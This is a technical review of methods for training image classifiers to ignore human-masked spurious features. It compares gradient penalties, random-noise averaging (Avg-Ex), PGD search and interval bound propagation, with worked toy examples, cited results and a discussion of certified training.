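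The threshold causes a further problem. If the squared error is just under 0.01 at every input, then C is zero for φ = 0.01 and the bound allows no change in the output. But the output could still vary by almost 0.2, from almost 0.1 below the label to almost 0.1 above it.

The comparison between the methods is also uneven. The proof of Theorem 2 uses robust training only through C, so the same bound would apply to a gradient-penalised model with the same coverage. Showing an advantage for worst-case training would require evidence that it achieves a lower C in practice.

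### Evidence from neural networks

Heo and colleagues extend the argument to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The paper assumes that the masked gradient is zero at every training point. It states that moving the masked features by Δx then changes the output by Θ((‖v‖² + ‖w‖²) · ‖Δx‖). Weight decay shrinks these squared norms, which would explain why the gradient penalty depends on weight decay.

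However, the inequality gives only an upper limit on how much the output can change, so large weights allow a large change but don't guarantee one. If a network had enormous weights on the core features and zero weights on the masked ones, the masked features would have no effect. The upper limit also holds without a gradient penalty, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. Small weights therefore make a network steady, whichever method trained it.

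Their toy experiment provides more direct evidence that the problem occurs in training. They fitted a three-layer network to points in a plane whose class depended only on the horizontal coordinate, so the ideal boundaries are vertical lines. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical close to the training points but curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight decay straightened it. IBP-Ex, which uses interval bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the masked worst-case loss and trains on that bound, gave nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

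The evidence is a set of plots, without error rates, from a single two-dimensional dataset. They show that a network can satisfy the penalty locally and still depend on the masked input elsewhere. They don't show how often this happens with images, or whether training on the interval bound has a smoothing effect of its own. Ghitu and colleagues later found signs that weight decay is responsible for much of the effect of several earlier methods.

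Heo and colleagues measured the gradients of their best Decoy-MNIST models on the training images. The median size of the masked gradient was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex, so the penalty shrank the masked gradient as intended. But the median ratio of masked to core gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and only 0.05 with IBP-Ex. The penalty had made the model less sensitive to the digit as well as to the decoy, probably because flattening the whole function is an easy way to flatten the masked part. IBP-Ex kept the model sensitive to the digit but left a sizeable gradient on the decoy, so they also tried combining the two methods.

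## How do random sampling and gradient search estimate the worst case?

The simplest replacement for the inner maximisation is to try random changes to the masked region. Avg-Ex draws K perturbations for each training example from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, multiplies each one by the mask, and averages the losses. Heo and colleagues minimise this objective, again summing over all examples (x, y, m):

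Σ { ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + (α/K) Σⱼ ℓ(f(x + εⱼ ⊙ m; θ), y) }

where j runs from 1 to K. The noise level σ takes the place of the budget κ, and they chose it from 0.03, 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2.

If all K draws lie in the box, neither their average loss nor their largest loss can exceed the maximum loss in the box. More draws can bring the largest loss closer to that maximum, but the average converges to the mean loss, which is usually much lower. Gaussian noise has no fixed limit, so some draws can fall outside the box and produce a higher loss. When σ equals κ, about a third of the noise values exceed the budget. For a patch of 1,000 pixels, σ must be about a quarter of κ for 94% of the draws to lie entirely inside the box.

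The shortfall grows with the number of masked pixels. With κ = 1, the shortcut model with weights (1, 3) and both inputs equal to 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.313, but its average loss over uniformly random changes in the box is 0.056. If the masked input is instead spread over a patch of 900 pixels, each equal to 1 and with a weight of 3/900, the worst change still lowers the logit by 3, because it darkens every pixel at once. Independent random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the logit by only about 0.06, so the average loss falls to 0.018, the same as the clean loss. Even the largest loss among a million draws would be only about 0.024.

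### Core Risk Minimization

Core Risk Minimization, which Singla and colleagues introduced with their million ImageNet masks, is a forerunner of Avg-Ex. It minimizes the average loss under Gaussian noise outside the core region, with no separate clean loss. The masks mark the core region and can be soft, with values between 0 and 1. Pixels with higher mask values receive less noise.

Computing that average exactly is impractical, so they used a single draw per image. The networks overfit to the noise and became less accurate on clean images. Leaving the noise out of randomly selected batches, for example half of them, gave a better balance. In effect, this restores the clean loss that Avg-Ex includes from the start.

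They trained ResNet-50 networks four times with each method and measured core accuracy, which is accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core region:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% ± 2.0 |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% ± 6.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% ± 1.7 |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% ± 2.9 |

The gain from noise alone was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The combination did better and was more consistent. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so it measures resistance to that noise more directly than it measures independence from the background. A network could ignore Gaussian noise on a mountain and still use the mountain to recognise a marmot.

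### When the masked region repeats the answer

Heo and colleagues illustrate the weakness of averaging with a regression problem that has D irrelevant features, each an exact copy of the label y, and one core feature, which equals y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/K. Here K is the precision of the core feature, not the number of draws. The model is linear, and the mask covers all the irrelevant features.

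Proposition 1 states that Avg-Ex gives each copy a weight of 1/(D + K) and the core feature a weight of K/(D + K), so the total weight on the copies is D/(D + K). This total is 0.5 when D = K = 1 and 0.99 when D = 99 and K = 1. In the second case, the model relies almost completely on the copies, even though the mask marks every one of them as irrelevant.

The proof sets α and σ to 1 and leaves out the clean loss. After Avg-Ex adds noise, each copy is an independent estimate of y with error variance 1, and the core feature is another with error variance 1/K. The most accurate weighted average weights each estimate in proportion to its precision, which is 1 for a copy and K for the core feature, so many noisy copies together can outweigh one core feature.

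Including the clean loss makes the problem worse, because the copies are perfect predictors on clean data. With α = 1, their share rises to 2D/(2D + K), or 0.67 for D = K = 1. Adding more noise lowers the share. Without the clean loss, the share for a general σ is D/(D + Kσ²), so σ must grow with the square root of D to hold it constant. For 99 copies and K = 1, a σ of about 10 brings the share back to 0.5.

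### Does worst-case training have the same weakness?

The proposition covers only Avg-Ex, though Heo and colleagues read it more widely, as a demonstration of the "curse of dimensionality for robustness-based methods". The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies worst-case training to the same problem and gives a different result.

Let W be the total weight on the copies, spread evenly, and 1 − W the weight on the core feature, with W between 0 and 1. If η is the noise in the core feature, the clean error has size (1 − W)|η|. Independent noise on the copies adds a variance of σ²W²/D, so the expected squared error is

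(1 − W)²/K + σ²W²/D

As D grows, the second term vanishes and the copies become almost free to use.

The worst perturbation instead moves every copy by κ in whichever direction increases the error. It shifts the prediction by κ times the sum of the copies' absolute weights, which is κW. The expected worst-case squared error is therefore

average of ((1 − W)|η| + κW)²

D does not appear, because dividing a weight among more copies leaves the sum of the absolute weights unchanged. The proof in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) uses a more general form of this fact, that the largest change in a linear prediction equals the size of the perturbation times the "dual norm" of the weights. When the budget limits each feature separately, this norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

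Minimising the two formulas for K = 1 gives these total weights on the copies:

| Training | D = 1 | D = 9 | D = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, σ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst case, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worst case, κ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With worst-case training, the copies receive no weight once κ reaches √(π/2), or about 1.25. Adding the clean loss with α = 1 doubles this threshold to about 2.5, and neither threshold depends on D.

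The dilution requires independent noise as well as averaging. If each draw added the same random number to all the copies, nothing would cancel out, and the share would stay at 1/(1 + K) for any number of copies. Averaging over changes that affect the whole region together therefore avoids the dilution, although in this example it never brings the weight to zero.

The proposition identifies a weakness of averaging over independent noise. Worst-case training avoids this weakness in a linear model, where the maximum can be computed exactly. In a deep network, a poor estimate of the maximum can leave the model dependent on the masked region. Heo and colleagues also mention this difficulty, and it is the more plausible explanation when gradient search performs poorly on a large mask.

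### Searching with gradients

PGD-Ex uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for a damaging change instead of waiting for a random one. Despite the name, the search climbs towards a higher loss. The standard version for a box works as follows:

1. Start from a perturbation ε inside the box, either zero or random.
2. Hold the model's parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + ε ⊙ m.
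3. Move each entry of ε by a fixed step, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Multiply ε by the mask, which discards any change to the core features.
5. Clip every entry to the range from −κ to κ. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

The final ε replaces the true maximum in the objective, and the parameter update treats it as a constant.

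The third step uses only the sign of the gradient because each feature has its own limit. Changing one pixel does not reduce how much another can change, so the best small perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, even those with small gradients.

In the shortcut model with weights (1, 3), the loss gradient with respect to the masked input is negative, so with κ = 1 and a step size of 0.25, each step lowers that input by 0.25. Over four steps, the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.038, 0.079, 0.160 and 0.313, which is the true maximum. Any further step would move the input outside the box, and clipping would return it to the edge. The core input has a gradient too, but the mask keeps it at 1.

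Gradient search follows the same path in the 900-pixel version, because all the pixels decrease together. It takes four steps to find the worst case, which a million random draws would miss.

This example is easy because the loss keeps rising to the edge of the box. In a deep network, the loss can have many peaks, and the search may stop at a lower one. PGD, like random draws from the box, can therefore underestimate the maximum but never overestimate it. A low loss after the search may mean that the model is robust or that the search failed.

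### Steps and budget

Heo and colleagues ran seven PGD steps and used held-out validation images to choose κ from the range 0.03 to 5. On Decoy-MNIST, the validation images had misleading decoys, like the test images. This makes it much easier to choose a good κ than if the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training data.

For a fixed number of steps, a larger budget κ requires larger steps to search the whole box. To get from the centre of the box to its edge in seven steps, each step must cover at least κ/7, which is 0.14 for κ = 1 and 0.71 for κ = 5. Steps that large can jump over a narrow region of high loss, but smaller ones may not reach the edge.

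Heo and colleagues saw little benefit from using more than seven steps, although more steps should give a better estimate of the maximum. They compared 7 and 25 steps with budgets of 0.03, 0.3, 1, 3 and 5. On the plant images, neither the number of steps nor the budget made much difference. On the skin lesions, results were stable across the budgets with seven steps, but worst-group accuracy became unstable with 25.

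They do not explain the instability. A stronger search changes what the model trains on, which could upset the balance between the groups. The instability could also be partly noise, since the worst-group accuracy of PGD-Ex on these images had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points over three runs, even at the chosen setting. Either way, the result is a reason to test different numbers of steps rather than assume that a longer search always trains a better model.

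### Why a flat starting point needs randomness

PGD does not move if the gradient is exactly zero at its starting point. This can happen in the ReLU step model of the four-pixel X-ray because the model's logit changes only between tag values of 0.25 and 0.75. A search that starts from image A, where the tag value is 1, therefore misses the shortcut, as the gradient penalty does.

A random start can avoid this. With κ = 1, the tag can take any value from 0 to 2. A search that starts below 0.25 is already at the maximum loss. One that starts between 0.25 and 0.75 can follow the slope there with suitable steps. One that starts above 0.75 stays stuck. A uniformly random start therefore succeeds 37.5% of the time. Training returns to the same image many times, and if the model did not change in between, ten independent starts would have only a 0.9% chance of all failing.

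Random starts are much less effective for a large patch. Suppose the tag covers 1,000 pixels and the same step depends on their average brightness. If each pixel starts at an independent random value between 0 and 2, high and low values cancel out, so the average is almost always very close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The search can escape only if the average starts below 0.75, almost 14 standard deviations away. The same cancellation weakens Avg-Ex. Starting with one random shift for the whole patch would restore the 37.5% chance of escape.

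Real networks are rarely this flat, so a gradient search usually finds some slope to follow. But the example shows that a random start can work very differently with one pixel than with a thousand.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Researchers have also proposed objectives that put more weight on damaging perturbations than an average does, without depending entirely on the worst one. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, review two earlier formulas. One averages the q-th power of the loss and takes the q-th root. The other is

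(1/t) · log(average of e^(t · loss))

Both measures give the ordinary average when q = 1 or as t approaches 0. As q or t grows, they approach the highest loss, ignoring only perturbations that have zero probability. Robey and colleagues point out that the q-based measure is hard to compute during training and that the gradients of the t-based measure become unstable when t is large. It is also unclear how a particular q or t relates to robustness.

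Their alternative is to choose a fraction ρ of the perturbations to ignore. If ρ is 0.1, the target is the level that the loss exceeds for at most 10% of random perturbations. This level is hard to optimise directly, so they minimise an upper bound on it, the average of the worst 10% of losses. Finance uses the same quantity under the name conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it equals the minimum over a threshold a of

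a + (1/ρ) · average of max(0, loss − a)

The algorithm draws a set of random perturbations and adjusts the threshold a until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it. It then updates the model using only the perturbations whose losses exceed a. The same procedure would work with a mask m, by multiplying each perturbation by m.

For the shortcut model with κ = 1 and uniformly random changes, these objectives do lie between the average and the maximum when there is a single masked pixel. With the 900-pixel patch, they collapse towards the average:

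| Objective | One masked pixel | 900 masked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| Loss exceeded by 10% of changes | 0.184 | 0.020 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.244 | 0.020 |
| Maximum loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |

Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, with changes drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball. For any ρ above zero and up to one half, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of input features d grows, but at ρ = 0 it doesn't shrink. They present this as an advantage, since the model becomes robust to nearly all perturbations with almost no extra error, but it is a drawback for a masked shortcut. Removing a hospital tag means changing many pixels together, which independent noise almost never does, so robustness to nearly all random changes is little evidence that the model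 is robust to removing the tag.

Their experiments, which perturbed whole images without masks, show how much accuracy under random perturbations can differ from accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a model trained with their method correctly classified 88.6% of images under at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 82.3% for PGD training. When a PGD attack chose the perturbation, their method's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for PGD training. Training on random noise did no better against the attack (1.1%) than ordinary training (1.3%). They also report that a smaller ρ improves accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy.

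*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of probabilistic robustness, notes that few training methods are designed for it. It supports the approach by arguing that many applications only need to keep the risk of a damaging change below an acceptable level. That argument assumes that the random perturbations resemble what the model will encounter. For a spurious patch, the change that matters is its absence, which is common in practice but almost never produced by pixel noise. If the random draws removed whole patches or replaced them with ones from other images, the average would reflect the model's reliance on the patch.

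*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines random noise with gradient search. The method starts from a random image and alternates between adding Gaussian noise and taking a gradient step that raises the loss while pulling the image back towards the original. It then weights each resulting example by e^(−β · loss), so that extreme examples count for less.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the method again made predictions more robust to noise than PGD training did, but less robust in the worst case. Predictions withstood 80.6% of random perturbations at the largest noise level tested, compared with 77.0% after PGD training. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% after PGD training.

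Zhang and colleagues prove that with the full weighting and many perturbations per image, the estimated gradient converges to the average gradient under their Gaussian noise distribution. Avg-Ex estimates essentially the same average, so the weighting cancels the effect of the search.

In practice, the method uses one perturbation per image and a very small β, such as 0.001, because a larger β would concentrate the weight on the easiest images. With β = 0.001, an example whose loss is higher by 5 receives only 0.5% less weight, so the method is close to ordinary training on the examples the noisy search finds. Removing the weights lowered robustness to the largest noise from 67.1% to 64.0% for one network on CIFAR-100, but made no difference for another (59.8% in both cases). It is hard to see how such nearly equal weights could produce the 3.1-point gain.

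### Networks that choose which features to protect

The masked search also works when no person supplies a mask. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains a network to select the input features that are enough to determine its prediction. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each feature along with its prediction, and selects the features that score at least 0.5.

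Each training step passes the input through the network twice. On the second pass, the selected features keep their values while the others change. One version makes these changes with PGD from a random start, using the same kind of sign steps as PGD-Ex but with the unselected features in place of the human mask. The loss has three parts: the usual prediction loss, a penalty if the changed input no longer gives the original prediction, and a penalty on the sum of the scores, which keeps the selection small.

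With changes of up to 0.12 per feature, the results were:

| Dataset | Features selected | Selection sufficient | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% of images | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% of images | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% of images | −4.7 points |

These figures show that a network can learn to withstand a PGD search over most of the image without losing much accuracy, at least on the smaller datasets. But the allowed changes were small, and a selection that suffices against changes of 0.12 might fail against changes large enough to erase a patch. Bassan and colleagues also note that it is computationally hard to prove that a selection is sufficient for every change in a box.

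Unlike PGD-Ex, their method tests whether the selected features support the model's own prediction. The loss doesn't require those features to be legitimate, so a network that relies on a hospital tag can select the tag and keep the same prediction when everything else changes.

The penalty on the size of the selection can even favour such a shortcut. In the four-pixel X-ray with κ = 1, only one pixel needs protecting for the tag model, compared with two for the lung model. The selection may help a person notice the shortcut, but someone still has to decide that the tag should not count. In PGD-Ex, a person makes that decision before training by specifying the mask.

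## How does interval bound propagation guarantee a limit?

Even a long gradient search can underestimate the worst-case loss. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network on a handwritten eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no image within the perturbation budget that the network misclassified, but an exhaustive search of the same set of images found one that it classified as a two.

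Interval bound propagation (IBP) errs in the opposite direction. It computes a range that contains every output the network can produce inside the box, usually along with some outputs that it can't produce. IBP-Ex trains on the worst loss in that range, so

PGD loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

A low IBP loss proves that the model is robust inside the box, but a high loss may mean either that the model depends on the masked region or only that the computed range is too wide.

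### Passing a box through the network

IBP describes the possible values at each layer by a centre c and a radius r, both vectors with one entry per unit. At the input, the centre is x and the radius is κm, so the radius is κ for masked features and zero for core features.

A linear layer, which can be dense or convolutional, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. The box changes as follows:

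- centre: c becomes Wc + b
- radius: r becomes |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights

Output j rises most when each input i moves by its full radius rᵢ, up if its weight Wⱼᵢ is positive and down if it is negative. Each input then adds |Wⱼᵢ|rᵢ to the output, which is why the absolute values appear.

A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it maps the lowest input to the lowest output and the highest to the highest. An interval from l to u becomes one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The new centre is the midpoint of these two values, and the new radius is half the distance between them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the same rule works for other increasing functions, such as the sigmoid.

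For a linear model, the result is exact. When the shortcut model has weights (1, 3) and both inputs equal 1, the logit's interval has a centre of 1 + 3 = 4. With κ = 1, the radius is |1| × 0 + |3| × 1 = 3, so the logit lies between 1 and 7. The lower end gives a loss of 0.313, which is the true maximum.

The whole calculation takes about as much compute as two ordinary forward passes, however many pixels the mask covers. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) also carry the intervals through the backward pass, which bounds the input gradient.

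### From intervals to a loss

At the last layer, IBP gives a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ for the logit zⱼ of each class j. Heo and colleagues combine these into a set of worst-case logits, following Gowal and colleagues. The correct class y gets its lower bound, and every other class gets its upper bound. IBP-Ex then minimises this objective over all examples:

Σ { ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + α · ℓ(worst-case logits, y) }

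To see why the second term is an upper bound, write cross-entropy in terms of the differences between logits:

ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_y))

where the sum runs over the incorrect classes. At every point in the box, zⱼ is at most uⱼ and z_y is at least l_y. Each difference is therefore at most uⱼ − l_y, which is the difference between the worst-case logits. The loss rises with every difference, so no point in the box can have a higher loss than the worst-case logits do.

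There may be no single input that produces all of these logits. Suppose the last hidden unit h lies between 0 and 4, the logit for "healthy" is h, and the logit for "pneumonia" is h + 2. For a patient with pneumonia, the worst-case logits are 2 for pneumonia and 4 for healthy, which gives a loss of 2.13. But the pneumonia logit is always 2 higher than the healthy logit, so the true loss is 0.13 for every value of h.

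Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by bounding the difference between two logits directly. They merge the subtraction into the last linear layer, so that h cancels before they compute any interval. They found a small but consistent improvement from this. The IBP-Ex formula in Heo and colleagues' paper bounds each logit separately.

### What the intervals leave out

The same kind of error can occur at every layer. Take a network with a core input x₁ = 1 and a masked input x₂ between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, and its output is their sum:

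- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The x₂ terms in the two units cancel, so the output is (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2 for every allowed x₂, and the masked input has no effect.

IBP gives each hidden unit the interval from 0 to 2, which is correct for each unit alone. It then adds the two intervals to get an output range of 0 to 4. The output can't reach either extreme, because when one unit is 0 the other is 2. IBP still includes the extremes because it records each unit's range but not how the units vary together.

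If the output is the logit for the label +1, the true loss is 0.127 throughout the box, while the IBP loss is 0.693. Training on the bound therefore penalises a model that already ignores the masked input. The penalty falls if the masked weights shrink. With h₁ = max(0, x₁ + vx₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − vx₂), the results are:

| Masked weight v | True output | IBP range | IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
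| 1 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.153 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 to 2 | 0.127 |

Gradient descent on the bound pushes v towards zero, even though v doesn't affect the output. It puts no such pressure on the core weights at the first layer, because the core features have a radius of zero. IBP therefore favours networks that cut off the masked input early over networks that rely on a delicate cancellation later, which is its main attraction for masked training.

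The looseness can even help. The gradient penalty doesn't detect the step model in the four-pixel X-ray, and neither does masked worst-case training at κ = 0.25. IBP does, because it bounds the model's two ReLU units separately, which gives a lower bound of −2.5 on the logit for image A and a loss of 2.58. It doesn't depend on a nonzero gradient or a lucky starting point. At κ = 1, the IBP loss is 15, while the true worst-case loss is 2.58.

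Cutting off the masked input is harder when its position varies. In Heo and colleagues' version of Decoy-MNIST, the digit and the decoy swap sides at random, so the same first-layer weights process the decoy in one image and the digit in the next. Shrinking those weights would weaken the core features too. Convolutional layers have this problem by design, because they apply the same filters everywhere. The shared weights may be one reason IBP-Ex left a sizeable gradient on the decoy, though Heo and colleagues attribute the gradient to the large number of masked pixels.

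### The training schedule

IBP training usually fails if it starts with the full perturbation radius. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start the radius at zero and raise it slowly.

The two-unit network shows one reason. Suppose v starts at 2 and the budget κ is 1. Both hidden units then have a lower bound of 0, because the ReLU cuts off negative values. Reducing v slightly leaves both bounds at 0, so the IBP loss has zero gradient with respect to v. With a smaller budget of κ = 0.25, the lower bound on the output is 1, and reducing v to 1.9 raises it to 1.05, so the loss has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

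For IBP-Ex, Heo and colleagues increased κ linearly from 0 to a maximum and reduced α linearly from 1 to 0.5. They considered maximum values between 0.01 and 2, and usually kept the largest one for which training converged. A maximum chosen this way may be smaller than the change needed to erase the shortcut. For example, if training on a coloured patch converged only up to κ = 0.3, the bound would not cover removing the patch.

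The change in α is puzzling. In the IBP-Ex objective, α multiplies the bound, so lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would make the bound less important as training proceeds. Heo and colleagues describe this schedule as the standard procedure of Gowal and colleagues, but that procedure lowers the weight on the clean loss from 1 to 0.5 while raising the weight on the bound from 0 to 0.5. Heo and colleagues may have used α for the clean weight in their code, in which case the written objective doesn't match the schedule.

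The difference could matter, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for good settings and found that the shift from clean loss to bound was among the most important settings for plain IBP. Networks did better when training spent longer on the clean loss than earlier studies had allowed.

### Why depth and width loosen the bound

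Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for small networks, with fewer than four convolutional or feed-forward layers. Their own networks for skin lesions and plant leaves had four convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. In the plant network, the first dense layer has 200,704 inputs. They did not run IBP-Ex on their ImageNet subset, for which they used a pretrained ResNet-18.

The reason for the advice is that the error in the two-unit network compounds. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse it for networks without ReLUs, where the exact answer is easy to compute. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input radius r, the two output radii are:

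- exact: |W₂W₁|r
- IBP: |W₂||W₁|r

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative paths through the network can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, which prevents this cancellation. In the two-unit network, the paths from x₂ contribute 1 − 1 = 0 to the exact radius and 1 + 1 = 2 to the IBP radius.

Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius tightness. A value of 1 means that the bound is exact. In a network with random Gaussian weights and a hidden layer of width d, a sum of d terms with random signs typically has a size of about √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to d. The tightness is therefore roughly 1.25/√d, or 0.056 for a width of 500. With more layers, it shrinks exponentially. Their formula implies that IBP intervals in a random linear network are, on average, at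 least this many times too wide:

| Width of hidden layers | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 17 |
| 100 | 8 | 64 | 510 |
| 500 | 18 | 320 | 5,700 |

The factor does not depend on the number of masked pixels, although each additional pixel widens the interval. Wide two-layer ReLU networks do better by a factor of about 1.4.

IBP's bounds can keep loosening even when a system's true response stays small. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a system in which each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 15% and shifts it by a small perturbation. The true values never move further than about 4.7 times the size of one perturbation. But IBP must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright box, so its radius reaches 93 times that size after 20 steps and continues to grow.

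When a step only multiplies each number by a non-negative factor, as in the sequence model Mamba, nothing can cancel, so repeating the step does not itself loosen the bounds. The looseness comes from the parts of the network that compute those factors.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also attributes the growing error to the dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores. Solving an optimisation problem for each unit can account for these dependencies, but it takes much more computation than two forward passes.

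### How training tightens the bound

These figures describe untrained networks, and training on the bound changes them greatly. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with IBP and then compared the bound with an exact solver's result. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, IBP guaranteed an error rate of at most 8.21%, and the solver lowered this only to 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, where IBP guaranteed at most 55.88% and the solver lowered this to 49.98%.

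IBP training tightens the bound but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 after PGD training and 0.803 after IBP training, using a four-layer convolutional network. Accuracy on clean images was 81.2% with PGD and 63.0% with IBP. The bound is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, which greatly restricts what the network can compute. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the signs of only 19 of the 100 input-output effects can then be chosen freely.

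This problem should be smaller in masked training because only the paths from masked inputs have a radius. That is an inference from the formula, and it is weaker for convolutional filters because masked and core pixels share them.

Mao and colleagues also trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on the bound. The share of training images that IBP could certify was highest at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks should be able to fit more. Widening a seven-layer network helped, with diminishing returns, even though width loosens the bound before training. So the seven layers that Heo and colleagues used are not unreasonable, despite their own advice.

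### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Certified training means training a network so that a bound can prove its robustness. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent state-of-the-art methods are still based on IBP. *Position* (2025) notes that linear relaxations, which bound each unit by sloping lines instead of constants, are usually tighter but apply less generally. They have also been less successful in training, and Mao and colleagues cite evidence that tighter bounds make the optimisation problem harder.

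Newer methods use IBP more selectively:

- CROWN-IBP computes IBP intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the output.
- SABR finds a damaging point with PGD and passes only a small box around it through the network.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the IBP loss.

SABR and MTL-IBP do not provide the guarantee during training, because their loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. After training, a separate verifier tries to prove robustness for each test image. Exact verification is slow, and Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

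Progress has been smaller than the original papers suggested. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that tuned all the methods systematically, showed that the advantage of recent ones drops significantly when the older ones get the same care. Kaulen and colleagues went further and searched for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the correct prediction holds throughout the box. They list two good settings for each method on CIFAR-10, and these are the ones with the higher certified accuracy:

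| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

The newer methods are clearly better with the small budget. With the larger one, plain IBP certifies as many images as any of them, and they improve only clean accuracy. All the figures are somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. The results were worse when they tuned on separate validation images.

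These tests perturb every pixel, and Heo and colleagues combined masks only with plain IBP, so neither study shows how the newer methods perform with masks. Adapting these methods looks simple. SABR, for example, could run its PGD search inside the mask and give its small box a nonzero radius only there.

It is also unclear whether the lack of progress at larger budgets applies to masks, where κ may be 1 or more but most pixels stay fixed. The sum of the input radii gives a rough comparison. For a patch of 900 pixels with κ = 1, the sum is 900 per colour channel, compared with 1,574 for perturbing all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255. A small patch might therefore be no harder than the standard test, but a mask over half the image with the same κ would have a sum of about 25,000.

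### What a certificate covers

IBP certifies a prediction if the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class. No allowed change to the masked region can then alter the prediction. The certificate holds for one trained model, one input, one mask and one κ.

Small differences in any of these can matter. The shortcut model with weights (1, 3) predicts the label +1 when its logit is positive:

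| Core input | Masked input | κ | Range of the logit | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 7 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 8.5 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 to 5.5 | No |

Even the certified prediction in the first row depends heavily on the masked input, since the probability of the label +1 varies from 0.73 to more than 0.99 within the box.

A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. A model that calls every patient healthy would get a certificate for every image, mask and κ. A model without a certificate may still be robust, because the bound may be too loose.

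Certificates for the training images do not extend to a new patient. Checking a new X-ray requires another pass of IBP and a mask to define the box being checked, so a person or a program has to locate the hospital tag on the new image. The correct diagnosis isn't necessary, because IBP can test whether the model's own prediction is stable. The trained model can make predictions without a mask, but they have no guarantee.

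The value of κ determines which changes the guarantee covers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, κ = 1 lets each masked pixel take any value, so a certificate would show that no change within the masked region could alter this prediction. With κ = 0.1, the certificate would not cover removing the tag.

Xie and Alanwar point out that their certificates hold for exact arithmetic, not for a deployed network that rounds its calculations to 32 bits. They recomputed most of the certificates with rounding that always widens the interval, which guards against errors in computing the bound itself.

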